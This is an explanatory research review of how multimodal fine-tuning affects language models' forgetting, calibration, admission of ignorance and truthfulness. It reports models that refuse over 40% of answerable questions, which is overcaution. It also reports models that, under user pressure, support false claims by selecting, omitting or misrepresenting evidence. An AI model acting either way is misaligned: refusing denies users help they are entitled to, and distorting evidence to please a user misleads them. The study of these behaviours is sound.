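Janus-Pro-7B is a unified model that both answers questions about images and generates them. It generates each image as 576 tokens, using the same backbone that predicts words but a separate output head. Training it to generate either images or text could therefore make it worse at the other.

Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, tested this with LoRA. They chose material that Janus-Pro handled poorly, because training on familiar material might change the model too little to cause any forgetting. The text targets were poetry, medical abstracts and Welsh, and the image targets were an anime style and line sketches. They measured text ability by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

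A single training run left the abilities it didn't target almost unchanged. Training on Welsh cut perplexity on Welsh text from 40.7 to 9.6, while accuracy on MMLU fell only from 49.2% to 49.0% and the model's pictures hardly changed. Training on the anime style raised perplexity on general English text from 13.7 to 13.8. The largest side effect, a small drop in visual understanding after training on line sketches, could be due to chance.

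### Damage after a second run

Colasurdo and colleagues then trained Janus-Pro three times in succession, continuing with the same LoRA weights each time. They tried two orders, both with the anime style in the middle.

| After training on | Welsh perplexity | Medical perplexity | General English perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 40.7 | 12.8 | 13.7 | 48.1 |
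| Welsh | 9.6 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 47.7 |
| Welsh, anime | 4,634 | 140.2 | 229.8 | 47.2 |
| Welsh, anime, medicine | 40.8 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 47.7 |
| Medicine | 40.8 | 8.7 | 11.9 | 48.1 |
| Medicine, anime | 279,441 | 13,513 | 1,950 | 44.0 |
| Medicine, anime, Welsh | 9.6 | 10.9 | 12.4 | 46.5 |

Training on anime pictures was harmless to the original model, but when it followed a text run, it raised general English perplexity by a factor of 10 to 100. The model trained on Welsh and then anime produced only blank space when asked to continue an English sentence, though it could still draw in the new style.

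That model's MMLU score barely changed. The test compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed answers, so a model can do well on it without being able to write. Much of the model's knowledge had evidently survived, even though it could no longer express that knowledge in text. The damage went further in the other order, where MMLU fell by four points and scores for visual understanding also dropped.

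The third run returned general English to its earlier level, although it trained only on medical or Welsh text. It seems unlikely that such narrow material retaught the model general English, so most of that ability was probably still in the weights. The model did not recover the Welsh from the first run, and its Welsh perplexity after the third run was 40.8, almost the same as at the start.

A single before-and-after test could easily miss this damage. A test after the first run would show no problem. Testing general English before the first run and after the third would also show none, because the third run repaired the collapse. Only a test of Welsh would reveal the lasting loss. Retesting both languages after every run would catch the collapse and the lasting loss.

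### Why a lower learning rate did not prevent it

Colasurdo and colleagues trace the collapse to what the training objective leaves out. For an image run, it can be written as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \lambda_{\text{image}} K_{\text{image}} + \lambda_{\text{text}} K_{\text{text}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}$ measures errors in predicting image tokens. Each $K$ is the KL divergence between the trained model's predictions and the original model's, for images or for text, and each $\lambda$ sets how much that divergence counts toward the loss. In the runs above, $\lambda_{\text{text}}$ was zero, so the loss did not penalize damage to the text predictions, however severe.

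A lower learning rate makes each change to the weights smaller but does nothing else to protect the text predictions. Colasurdo and colleagues took a model already trained on Welsh and repeated its anime training at a fifth of the learning rate. Welsh perplexity rose to 669 instead of 4,634, which was still 16 times that of the original model, which had never trained on Welsh. The pictures were also no closer to the anime style than the original model's.

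Setting $\lambda_{\text{text}}$ to 1 worked much better. This anchors the text predictions to the original model's, here on Wikipedia text. General English perplexity ended at 13.5 instead of 229.8, and the model learned the anime style as well as before. The test text came from the same Wikipedia collection as the anchoring text, so the anchoring may protect performance on other kinds of writing less. Welsh perplexity still rose to 168.8, because the original model was poor at Welsh and anchoring to it could not preserve what the first run had added.

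The missing term cannot be the whole explanation, because it was also missing when Colasurdo and colleagues trained the original model on anime pictures, and that run did no harm to text. Continuing with the same LoRA weights may have contributed, but the team did not test this by starting each run with a fresh set. When they repeated the second run with different starting conditions, the damage was similar, but all of these results come from one model.

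Longer sequences can do much less harm. In *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained four unified models on seven visual understanding tasks and then taught them to draw 19 new subjects, one after another. The drawing rounds hardly affected Janus-Pro's visual understanding. Chameleon's fell by an average of 3.6 points; it shares its weights fully between images and text. BAGEL lost nothing, because it generates images with separate weights. The researchers trained Janus-Pro at a tenth of the learning rate in Colasurdo and colleagues' main runs and mixed in unrelated examples. They did not measure text perplexity, so they could have missed damage to the model's writing.

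The models lost recently learned abilities much more easily. When the four models learned the 19 subjects in sequence, each model's score for how well its pictures of the first subject matched their description fell by 84–90%. The results again depended on when the models were tested. During the visual understanding tasks, Janus-Pro's score on MMBench, a general test of visual understanding, fell from 84.8% to 17.5% after a round of training on captions, then recovered almost completely in later rounds.

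## Confidence and calibration

Most of the tests so far measure only whether an answer is right. A model's confidence also matters, because software often uses it to decide when to search for information, withhold an answer or ask a person to check it. Multimodal fine-tuning could make that confidence less reliable without changing the stored facts. A derived model might be right as often as its backbone but report much higher confidence.

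### Expected calibration error

For a multiple-choice question, confidence usually means the probability that the model gives to the option it chooses. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into $M$ groups by confidence, then compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{N_m}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is a group, $N_m$ is the number of answers in it and $N$ is the total. Researchers often use ten groups, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 90%, of which 45 (75%) are right. It gives another 40 with an average confidence of 50%, of which 24 (60%) are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.10, so

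$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.13$$

Across all 100 answers, average confidence is 74% and accuracy is 69%, a difference of 5 points. ECE is larger because overconfidence in one group does not cancel underconfidence in the other. If a model is overconfident in every group, ECE is average confidence minus accuracy. A fall in accuracy then raises ECE even when confidence stays the same.

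A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful. A model that is right half the time and always 50% confident has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to check.

### Opposite results for the same two models

Two studies that measured the calibration of Vicuna-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B on typed multiple-choice questions disagree. Chen and colleagues found little change on MMLU. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, found that expected calibration error (ECE) doubled on a mixture of MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions. Ratzlaff and colleagues tested the same two models but measured only accuracy.

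| Study | Questions | Accuracy, Vicuna → LLaVA (%) | ECE, Vicuna → LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | MMLU | 37.5 → 42.1 | 0.213 → 0.224 |
| Chen and colleagues | ARC | 70.0 → 78.5 | 0.033 → 0.022 |
| Kim and colleagues | MMLU and ARC | 53.9 → 39.8 | 0.201 → 0.420 |
| Ratzlaff and colleagues | MMLU | 48.6 → 49.4 | – |
| Ratzlaff and colleagues | ARC-Easy | 75.5 → 76.2 | – |

Chen and colleagues also compared three other pairs. On MMLU, calibration worsened for both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and improved for Qwen-VL-Chat and a LLaVA model built on Llama 2. Across their five text benchmarks, ECE fell in 13 of 20 comparisons. They conclude that calibration did not significantly deteriorate, which is fair on average, but a few changes were large. On OpenBookQA, ECE rose from 0.064 for Vicuna-13B to 0.177 for LLaVA-13B, because confidence increased by 16 points and accuracy by only 5.

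Kim and colleagues repeated their comparison with two other measures of confidence. One was semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. The other was the margin between the model's most probable tokens. ECE rose from 0.071 to 0.120 with semantic entropy and from 0.092 to 0.162 with the margin. The increase therefore doesn't depend on one measure, but the same prompt could have distorted all three.

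Chen and colleagues also found a higher ECE for Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct (0.078) than for Qwen2.5-7B (0.034). As with Qwen-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, only the multimodal model had assistant tuning, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of vision. They cite earlier research in which assistant tuning alone made text models overconfident on multiple-choice questions.

Much of the conflict over calibration reflects changes in accuracy. If Vicuna and LLaVA were overconfident in every group, Kim and colleagues' figures imply that average confidence rose from about 74% in Vicuna to 82% in LLaVA. Accuracy fell by 14 points, which would account for nearly two thirds of the increase in ECE.

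### Why the two studies may disagree

Neither paper describes its text tests fully. Chen and colleagues used random subsets of each benchmark but don't say how large the subsets were. Kim and colleagues don't print the prompt for the text questions or say whether it included worked examples.

Each study has one score that looks out of place. Chen and colleagues measured Vicuna at 37.5% on MMLU, while Ratzlaff and colleagues measured 48.6% and *VILA* (2023), which introduced another family of vision-language models, reports 49.8%. Chen and colleagues may have drawn an unusually hard subset or used a prompt that suited Vicuna poorly. Such a prompt could also explain LLaVA's large apparent gains on other tests, such as 14 points on OpenBookQA, because LLaVA had been trained to answer with a letter.

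Kim and colleagues' score for LLaVA is unusually low. Weighting Ratzlaff and colleagues' MMLU scores and Chen and colleagues' ARC scores by the size of the full test sets (about 14,000 and 3,500 questions) gives estimates of about 53% for Vicuna and 55% for LLaVA. Kim and colleagues reported 53.9% for Vicuna, which is close to the estimate, but 39.8% for LLaVA, which is about 15 points below it. Their LLaVA also scored 48.0% on CommonsenseQA, where the other two studies measured 68.3% and 70.8%.

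LLaVA's weights can evidently produce better answers than Kim and colleagues obtained, so lost knowledge probably doesn't explain most of the drop. Two of their other results suggest a problem with how the model responded. LLaVA scored 32.5% on CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, and 34.0% on MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. Random guessing would score about 50% on either. In both sets, roughly two thirds of the items have the same correct answer, so a model that nearly always gave the other answer would score about a third.

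The studies also seem to have computed confidence differently. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.30 and the other three options 0.10 in total, with the remaining 0.60 on words that might begin a longer reply. Its confidence is 0.30 if the probabilities cover the whole vocabulary, but 0.75 if they are rescaled so that the four options sum to one. Kim and colleagues describe a calculation over the answer options, which suggests they rescaled. Chen and colleagues probably did not, because they report an average confidence of 0.182 for one model on visual maths problems, and the highest of four rescaled probabilities is always at least 0.25. This difference can change ECE greatly, but it cannot explain the disagreement about accuracy because it doesn't change which option scores highest.

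To settle the question, researchers could extract LLaVA's language weights, as Ratzlaff and colleagues did, and run them and Vicuna through the same text-only code. They would test both models on every question in MMLU and ARC, with the same number of worked examples, and report each benchmark separately. They would try several prompts, including the instruction from LLaVA's training, and rotate the order of the options so that a preference for one letter averaged out. They would compute confidence both ways from the same outputs and report it next to accuracy. They would also run the complete LLaVA model without an image to check whether the multimodal software itself affects the results. If LLaVA matched Vicuna with some prompts but scored much lower with others, the drop would reflect a change in how it responds to prompts.

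### Confidence in images and in descriptions

The effect of visual fine-tuning on confidence is clearer on questions about images, where confidence can rise even when accuracy doesn't. Chen and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 after stage one of training, which leaves the backbone unchanged, and again after stage two, which fine-tunes it. On MMBench, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 54% to 74% and its confidence from 45% to 76%, so it went from underconfident to roughly calibrated. On MathVerse, a set of visual maths problems, accuracy fell from 24% to 22% while confidence rose from 24% to 41%.

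They also replaced the images with accurate descriptions written by GPT-4V. After stage one, the models were much more confident with the descriptions than with the images, but after stage two the difference was slight. Some researchers have proposed that low confidence in images is a cause of sycophancy.

Kim and colleagues ran a similar substitution and measured accuracy too. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B 4,500 questions about photographs in three conditions:

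| Input with the question | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 88.3 | 0.088 |
| Description of the photograph | 72.3 | 0.254 |
| New image generated from the description | 84.4 | 0.149 |

LLaVA wrote the descriptions, and the image generator Stable Diffusion turned them back into pictures. A generated picture cannot contain any information about the original photograph that its description lacks, yet the generated pictures still restored most of the accuracy. Kim and colleagues therefore argue that missing information cannot fully explain the poor results with descriptions. They think LLaVA needs some visual input to estimate its own reliability.

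The generator does add details missing from the description, though. If a description leaves out the colour of a fire engine, the one in the picture will probably be red, which will often be right. LLaVA's training also included far more short questions about images than questions about long descriptions. The test shows that one model handles similar content differently in the two formats. It doesn't show forgetting, because Vicuna was never given the descriptions and might have done just as badly.

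The benefit almost disappeared on questions that originally had no image. Kim and colleagues generated a "helpful" picture for each MMLU and ARC question, which raised LLaVA's accuracy from 39.8% to 40.1% and lowered its ECE from 0.420 to 0.395.

### The Latent Imagination Module

Generating pictures is slow, so Kim and colleagues replaced that step with a small network called the Latent Imagination Module. It takes the text of a question and produces vectors in place of those LLaVA would normally receive from an image. It starts with a fixed set of learned vectors, one for each image patch LLaVA expects. Several cross-attention layers update these with information from the question, and the result goes into the positions an image would occupy.

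LLaVA's own weights stay frozen. Training adjusts only the module, so as to minimise

$$-\log P(y \mid x_T, \hat{z}_V)$$

where $y$ is the correct answer, $x_T$ the question and $\hat{z}_V$ the module's output, with a small penalty on large weights. Kim and colleagues trained it on 2,000 questions from the training sets of MMLU and ARC. On the test questions, accuracy rose from 39.8% to 62.2%, and ECE fell from 0.420 to 0.037.

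That accuracy is 8 points above Vicuna's, so the module did more than restore the backbone's performance. Unlike Vicuna, the module had been trained on the correct answers to similar questions. But 2,000 questions can hardly teach the facts needed for an exam as broad as MMLU, so most of the improvement probably came from better use of knowledge LLaVA already had. This is further evidence that LLaVA's original 39.8% understated its knowledge.

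The module probably does not "imagine" anything. Its training objective rewards correct answers, not resemblance to an image, so the vectors could be a learned instruction for answering multiple-choice questions. Kim and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations by filling the same positions with zeros, spaces, random vectors or blank images. None of these consistently helped, but none had been trained on the 2,000 questions. A fairer control would train an equally large set of ordinary prompt vectors, or attach the module to Vicuna.

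A test on ScienceQA also counts against the idea that the module only acts as a substitute image. LLaVA answered 54.5% of the questions correctly with the real pictures, 48.6% without them, and 56.8% with the module in their place. If the module only filled in for missing pictures, LLaVA should not have scored higher with it than with the real ones.

The module also improved average accuracy from 48.8% to 66.0% on eight kinds of task it had not been trained on. Part of this gain comes from CoLA and MRPC, where scores rose to 68% and 66%, about what a model would get by always giving the more common answer. That strategy is less likely to explain the rise on CommonsenseQA from 48% to 75%.

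Temperature scaling, a much simpler repair, also removed most of the overconfidence. It divides the model's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities, which makes every answer less confident without changing the ranking of the options. After Kim and colleagues chose that number using 500 questions, LLaVA's ECE fell from 0.420 to 0.095. This may be enough for a developer who needs only a usable confidence score on one kind of question.

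### Saying "I don't know"

Calibration matters most to users when a model can't answer a question. Several studies have tested whether multimodal models indicate when they can't answer, but none of those below tested the backbone language models, so they can't show that multimodal fine-tuning caused the behavior they report.

Chen and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 each question ten times and counted it as known only if all ten answers were right, a strict standard that treats a question with nine right answers as unknown. They then checked whether the model would admit ignorance on the unknown questions. Neither size of LLaVA ever did without being told to. Next, they added an instruction to say so if it didn't know. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model then said it didn't know.

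| Question set | 7B, unknown | 7B, known | 13B, unknown | 13B, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 27 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| SEED-Bench | 21 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| MobileVQA | 64 | 23 | 75 | 60 |
| PathVQA | 59 | 48 | 51 | 30 |

The instruction made the models more willing to decline, including on questions they could answer. On MMBench, the smaller model distinguished fairly well between questions it could and couldn't answer. On PathVQA, which covers medical images, it declined almost as often when it knew the answer as when it didn't. Chen and colleagues' overall honesty score for PathVQA still rose from 7% to 58%, because 93% of the questions counted as unknown and any increase in refusals would have raised it.

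They also wrote questions about news from July 2024, after the models' release. On a sample of 1,000, GPT-4o responded that it didn't know 6% of the time without the instruction and 70% with it. Claude 3 Haiku's rate rose from 13% to 68%. Such large increases from a one-sentence instruction suggest that these models could often detect that they lacked the answer, but didn't indicate this by default.

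### Confidence stated in words

A model can also state its confidence as a percentage, which works even when users can't see its probabilities. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models to reason, answer and then state their confidence this way. Most were badly overconfident. On MathVision, a set of visual maths problems, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 25% of the time with an ECE of 0.66, which implies an average stated confidence of about 91%.

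They used IsoBench, which presents the same problem as an image or as text, to separate the effect of input format from that of content. For instance, a mathematical function appears as a graph or as an equation.

| Model | ECE, image | ECE, text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.467 | 0.284 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.431 | 0.200 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| o1 | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| o4-mini | 0.110 | 0.058 |
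| o3 | 0.037 | 0.081 |

All of these models except o3 were better calibrated with text than with images. Xuan and colleagues explain that models often stay highly confident when they misread an image, so their stated confidence doesn't fall with their accuracy. This is a form of cross-modal misalignment that affects confidence as well as answers.

Accuracy alone doesn't determine calibration. On MMMU-Pro, o3 was right 74% of the time and o1 70%, but their ECEs were 0.047 and 0.245. Xuan and colleagues attribute o3's better calibration to its ability to use images within its reasoning. The only other model in their study with this ability, o4-mini, also from OpenAI, had an ECE of 0.388 on the MathVista maths benchmark. An undisclosed difference in o3's training could explain its results equally well.

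### Declining when the evidence is missing

*Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Moratelli, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models decline to answer when the material supplied to them doesn't contain the answer. It has 2,775 questions, most of them with an image, and the prompt tells the model to rely only on the evidence provided. That evidence may be absent, correct, misleading or a mixture. The table shows how often five models from 2025 declined.

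| Model | No evidence (%) | Correct evidence (%) | Only misleading evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4.5 | 5.1 | 13.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 70.9 | 47.1 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5 | 1.5 | 14.3 | 61.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 26.3 | 76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 65.0 | 41.7 | 88.3 |

Claude Opus 4 and Mistral Small declined most often when they should have, but they also refused more than 40% of the questions for which they had the correct evidence, so their caution was partly a general reluctance to answer. Qwen2.5-VL-32B tended to answer, declining only 4.5% of the time when it should have. That rate is low partly because Moratelli and colleagues kept only questions that four open models, including Qwen2.5-VL-32B, had all attempted without evidence and got wrong.

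Small changes in the prompt's wording changed these rates greatly. When the evidence was mixed, Mistral Small declined to answer 17% of the time with no instruction about refusing and 90% of the time with the strictest instruction. Its accuracy fell from 58% to 9%, although its weights and the evidence were the same. A large difference in how often a backbone and a derived model admit ignorance could therefore come from the prompt alone.

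Model size is a poor guide to how often a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. In *MoHoBench*, Zhu, Duan and colleagues gave 28 models more than 12,000 questions that the accompanying image could not settle, and the models declined only 21.3% on average. Llama 3.2 Vision 90B had the highest rate, at 55.3%, and QVQ-72B, a reasoning model of similar size, had the lowest, at 7.4%. Meta says that it left the language weights unchanged when it added vision to Llama 3.2, so that model's high rate may come from the underlying language model. A simple way to check would be to give the language model comparable unanswerable questions in text.

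## Common misconceptions and false premises in text-only questions

A model that seldom admits ignorance may also be easy to mislead. People often ask questions that rest on a popular myth or a false premise, and a good answer corrects the mistake. If multimodal fine-tuning makes a model more willing to answer, it could make the model less likely to correct these mistakes, even when no image is present.

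The main before-and-after evidence comes from Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2023). *Sight Beyond Text* concluded that visual training makes language models more truthful, but most of its case rests on TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose scores are easy to misread.

### What TruthfulQA measures

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The questions are meant to catch false answers that a model gives because they are common in its training text. Some questions contain a false premise, for example by asking how to defend yourself against a suspected vampire, while others only touch on a myth.

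An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would get a perfect score for truthfulness. The largest GPT-3 model answered 20.4% of questions truthfully with a standard prompt. A prompt that encouraged truthfulness raised this to 58.1% without any change to the model's weights, but the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%.

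Losing knowledge can raise a model's TruthfulQA score. The smallest GPT-3 model was truthful 37.0% of the time, a much higher rate than the largest. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model described what a mirror is, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. A model that hasn't learned the superstition can't repeat it. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that the most capable models now often score highest, but the untuned backbones in Tu and colleagues' study were raw text predictors like GPT-3.

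Researchers score TruthfulQA in three main ways. The single-choice score is the percentage of questions on which the model gives the one listed true answer a higher probability than any false one. The weighted score uses several true answers, $T$, and false answers, $F$, to each question $q$:

$$\text{score}(q) = \frac{\sum_{a \in T} P(a \mid q)}{\sum_{a \in T \cup F} P(a \mid q)}$$

For the third, the model writes its own answer. Lin and colleagues judged these answers by hand, but Tu and colleagues used ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording with reference answers. When Lin and colleagues tested a similar measure on answers written by a person, 94% of which were true, it matched human judgements only 72% of the time. A model could therefore lose points by changing its wording.

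A different weakness of the multiple-choice versions is that true answers tend to look different from false ones. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% without seeing the questions. In response, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) introduced a version with only two options per question. But according to *judging by the cover*, a basic classifier can still tell true answers from false ones in that version using six surface features, including word count, negation and hedging. Fine-tuning that changes which style of answer a model prefers could therefore change its score without changing its beliefs.

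### Six backbones before and after visual training

Tu and colleagues started from three untuned language models and three that were already instruction-tuned. They followed the original LLaVA recipe, with 80,000 examples in the second stage, and updated the language model either in full or with LoRA. They then removed the encoder and connector and tested the language model on text alone, using TruthfulQA and Ethics, a test of basic moral judgements. Each cell below gives the percentage before and after training.

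| Backbone | Instruction-tuned already? | Training | Ethics | TruthfulQA, written answers | TruthfulQA, single-choice | TruthfulQA, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | No | Full | 50.4 → 59.1 | 27.5 → 29.4 | 22.0 → 23.6 | 34.1 → 35.8 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | No | Full | 45.6 → 58.1 | 25.3 → 26.4 | 21.3 → 21.4 | 34.6 → 32.9 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | No | LoRA | 45.6 → 45.7 | 25.3 → 25.2 | 21.3 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 35.6 |
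| Llama 2 7B | No | Full | 45.8 → 65.4 | 32.3 → 31.5 | 25.2 → 27.8 | 38.9 → 40.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | No | LoRA | 45.8 → 46.1 | 32.3 → 37.9 | 25.2 → 32.1 | 38.9 → 46.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | Yes | Full | 66.6 → 60.4 | 45.4 → 29.3 | 32.0 → 23.8 | 47.0 → 35.8 |
| OpenAlpaca 3B | Yes | Full | 44.0 → 46.8 | 28.6 → 28.2 | 22.4 → 23.1 | 34.2 → 34.2 |
| OpenAlpaca 3B | Yes | LoRA | 44.0 → 44.0 | 28.6 → 28.6 | 22.4 → 24.6 | 34.2 → 38.0 |
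| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Yes | Full | 58.5 → 65.2 | 43.3 → 35.5 | 29.5 → 27.7 | 44.6 → 41.0 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Yes | LoRA | 58.5 → 58.6 | 43.3 → 44.6 | 29.5 → 29.4 | 44.6 → 44.6 |

Under full training, the untuned backbones mostly gained on TruthfulQA, but never by more than 2.6 points. With 817 questions, a difference of up to about 4 points between two single-choice scores could be chance. Vicuna and Llama 2-Chat scored lower on all three measures, and Vicuna's losses of 8 to 16 points are far too large to be chance. OpenAlpaca hardly changed, but it had scored little better than an untuned model before. Across all six backbones, full training lowered the score for written answers by an average of 3.7 points.

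Most scores stayed flat or rose with LoRA, and the paper's central claim depends on one LoRA result. After visual training with LoRA, Llama 2 beat Llama 2-Chat on the single-choice measure (32.1% against 29.5%) and the weighted one (46.0% against 44.6%), although Meta had tuned Llama 2-Chat with over a million human annotations. Llama 2-Chat still did better on written answers (43.3% against 37.9%). The large gain on Ethics came only from full training, so neither the LoRA version nor the fully trained version of Llama 2 achieved both improvements.

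The LoRA version of Llama 2 had also learned little about images. On POPE, the yes/no test about objects in pictures, it scored between 50.4% and 50.8%, no better than guessing, so it is a weak example of how multimodal fine-tuning affects a language model.

### What Vicuna lost

Vicuna is LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on about 125,000 chatbot conversations. After full visual training, the two models had almost identical TruthfulQA scores: 29.3% and 29.4% for written answers, 23.8% and 23.6% for single-choice, and 35.8% for both on the weighted measure. The visual training apparently erased the whole advantage Vicuna had gained from those conversations.

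Tu and colleagues' other text tests help to show what kind of loss this was.

| Backbone | Training | MMLU | GSM8K | MathQA | SQuAD | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | Full | 36.8 → 27.7 | 8.0 → 0.9 | 27.7 → 28.5 | 19.5 → 9.1 | 75.1 → 47.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | Full | 47.2 → 44.0 | 10.0 → 5.4 | 29.0 → 29.4 | 19.3 → 10.1 | 78.1 → 52.5 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | Full | 26.7 → 26.5 | 2.4 → 1.7 | 26.4 → 25.8 | 20.7 → 8.6 | 65.6 → 53.6 |
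| OpenLLaMA 3B | LoRA | 26.7 → 26.8 | 2.4 → 3.1 | 26.4 → 26.3 | 20.7 → 18.8 | 65.6 → 66.3 |
| OpenAlpaca 3B | Full | 24.9 → 24.5 | 0.1 → 0.0 | 24.6 → 25.6 | 28.2 → 12.1 | 71.1 → 69.0 |
| OpenAlpaca 3B | LoRA | 24.9 → 24.3 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 24.6 → 25.4 | 28.2 → 24.2 | 71.1 → 71.1 |

After visual training, Vicuna kept most of its MMLU score and still beat the visually trained LLaMA by 16 points. Its knowledge had not fallen back to LLaMA's level, so its drop on TruthfulQA probably reflects a change in how it answered. The BoolQ results also suggest this. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about a passage in the prompt, so a model needs few stored facts, yet LLaMA and Vicuna both fell to about the level of guessing.

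LLaMA's single-choice truthfulness score rose by 1.6 points, but its MMLU accuracy fell by 9 points to almost the 25% expected from guessing. Calling the model more "truthful" would therefore be misleading, since it hardly became a more reliable source of facts.

### Text does most of the work

To isolate the effect of the images, Tu and colleagues repeated the training with the same questions and answers but no images. The resulting models did almost as well on TruthfulQA and Ethics. Including the images added an average of 2.5 points across three models and three measures. Even this difference may overstate the benefit of the images, because training a model to describe images it never receives could teach it to make things up.

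The kind of text also mattered. When Tu and colleagues trained Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat on 20,000 examples of one type at a time, conversations generally helped most on Ethics, while detailed descriptions and reasoning exercises helped more on TruthfulQA.

These results suggest that LLaVA's data worked mainly as ordinary instruction tuning. GPT-4 had written the answers, so an untuned model could learn a better way of responding from them. Vicuna and Llama 2-Chat already had a way of responding that scored better on TruthfulQA, and training on the same answers partly replaced it. Training on this dataset can therefore raise or lower TruthfulQA scores, but the study gives little reason to think that images themselves make a model more or less truthful.

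*Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a related decline in instruction following. Llama 2-Chat became worse at following instructions after fine-tuning on any of three visual datasets, but also after fine-tuning on one of two text-only datasets. Further training can evidently disrupt a chat model's existing behavior even when the data contains no images.

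### No clear replication in newer models

All of Tu and colleagues' backbones date from 2023 and have 3 or 7 billion parameters. Their results may not apply even to LLaVA-1.5, which had a larger and more varied training set. Ratzlaff and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5 with its backbone, a later version of Vicuna, as did Kim and colleagues, but neither team ran TruthfulQA.

*Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) reports text-only TruthfulQA scores of 45.9% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and 46.5% for ShareGPT4V-7B, a similar vision-language model. A training method that emphasises visual information changed these scores by less than 0.2 points. But the paper compares two versions of each vision-language model without including the language model it was built from, so the results cannot show how the first round of visual training affected the scores.

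No published study appears to have repeated Tu and colleagues' comparison with recent models. The nearest result comes from Du and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B on recordings and found that its truthfulness fell 29 points on spoken questions.

### Questions that take something false for granted

TruthfulQA mostly tests whether a model repeats a myth. A user who already believes the myth may build it into the question, which puts more pressure on the model to accept it.

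*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) found a false premise in roughly a quarter of about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. For example, one person asked how power plants store current, but power plants don't store it. Annotators decided whether a premise was false by reading the most upvoted reply, and a third annotator settled disagreements. The questions are realistic, but the labels depend on the forum's users being right. Many of the false premises are also subtle, such as a mistaken link between two true facts, so a model can miss one without being especially credulous.

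*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) separates a model's knowledge from its agreement with the user more clearly. It turns each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five requests. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx lies east of the Nile, the user first asks the model, in neutral terms, to verify it. In the second request, the user mentions having heard the claim. In the third, the user calls it widely accepted and asks for evidence. In the fourth, the user asks for help with an article confirming it, and in the fifth, the user demands a report confirming it.

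With its reasoning off, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, rejected 72.7% of false claims in the neutral version of the request. Over the next four versions, this fell to 59.4%, 47.9%, 30.0% and 15.5%. The weights and the claims were the same throughout, so lost knowledge cannot explain the decline. The table compares the neutral request with the demand for a report, and its overall column also includes a few partly true claims.

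| Model | False claims (%) | True claims (%) | All claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, no reasoning | 72.7 → 15.5 | 46.8 → 75.7 | 59.5 → 44.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 78.8 → 29.6 | 63.8 → 81.2 | 70.6 → 54.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 80.0 → 55.2 | 57.5 → 81.5 | 68.2 → 67.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 78.9 → 52.9 | 66.9 → 87.2 | 72.2 → 69.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium reasoning | 79.2 → 63.3 | 68.6 → 75.0 | 73.3 → 68.4 |
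| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 84.0 → 58.8 | 80.3 → 91.4 | 81.2 → 73.9 |

Every model did better on true claims and worse on false ones, which is what a growing tendency to agree would produce. Qwen3-8B gained 24 points on true claims and lost 25 on false ones, so its overall accuracy fell by less than one point and would not reveal the change on its own.

Reasoning made models somewhat better at handling false claims, but wording still affected their responses. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen3-32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the reasoning expressed some uncertainty, and in 43% the model selected, omitted or misrepresented evidence. Some of these models may have had enough information to object but still written what the user wanted.

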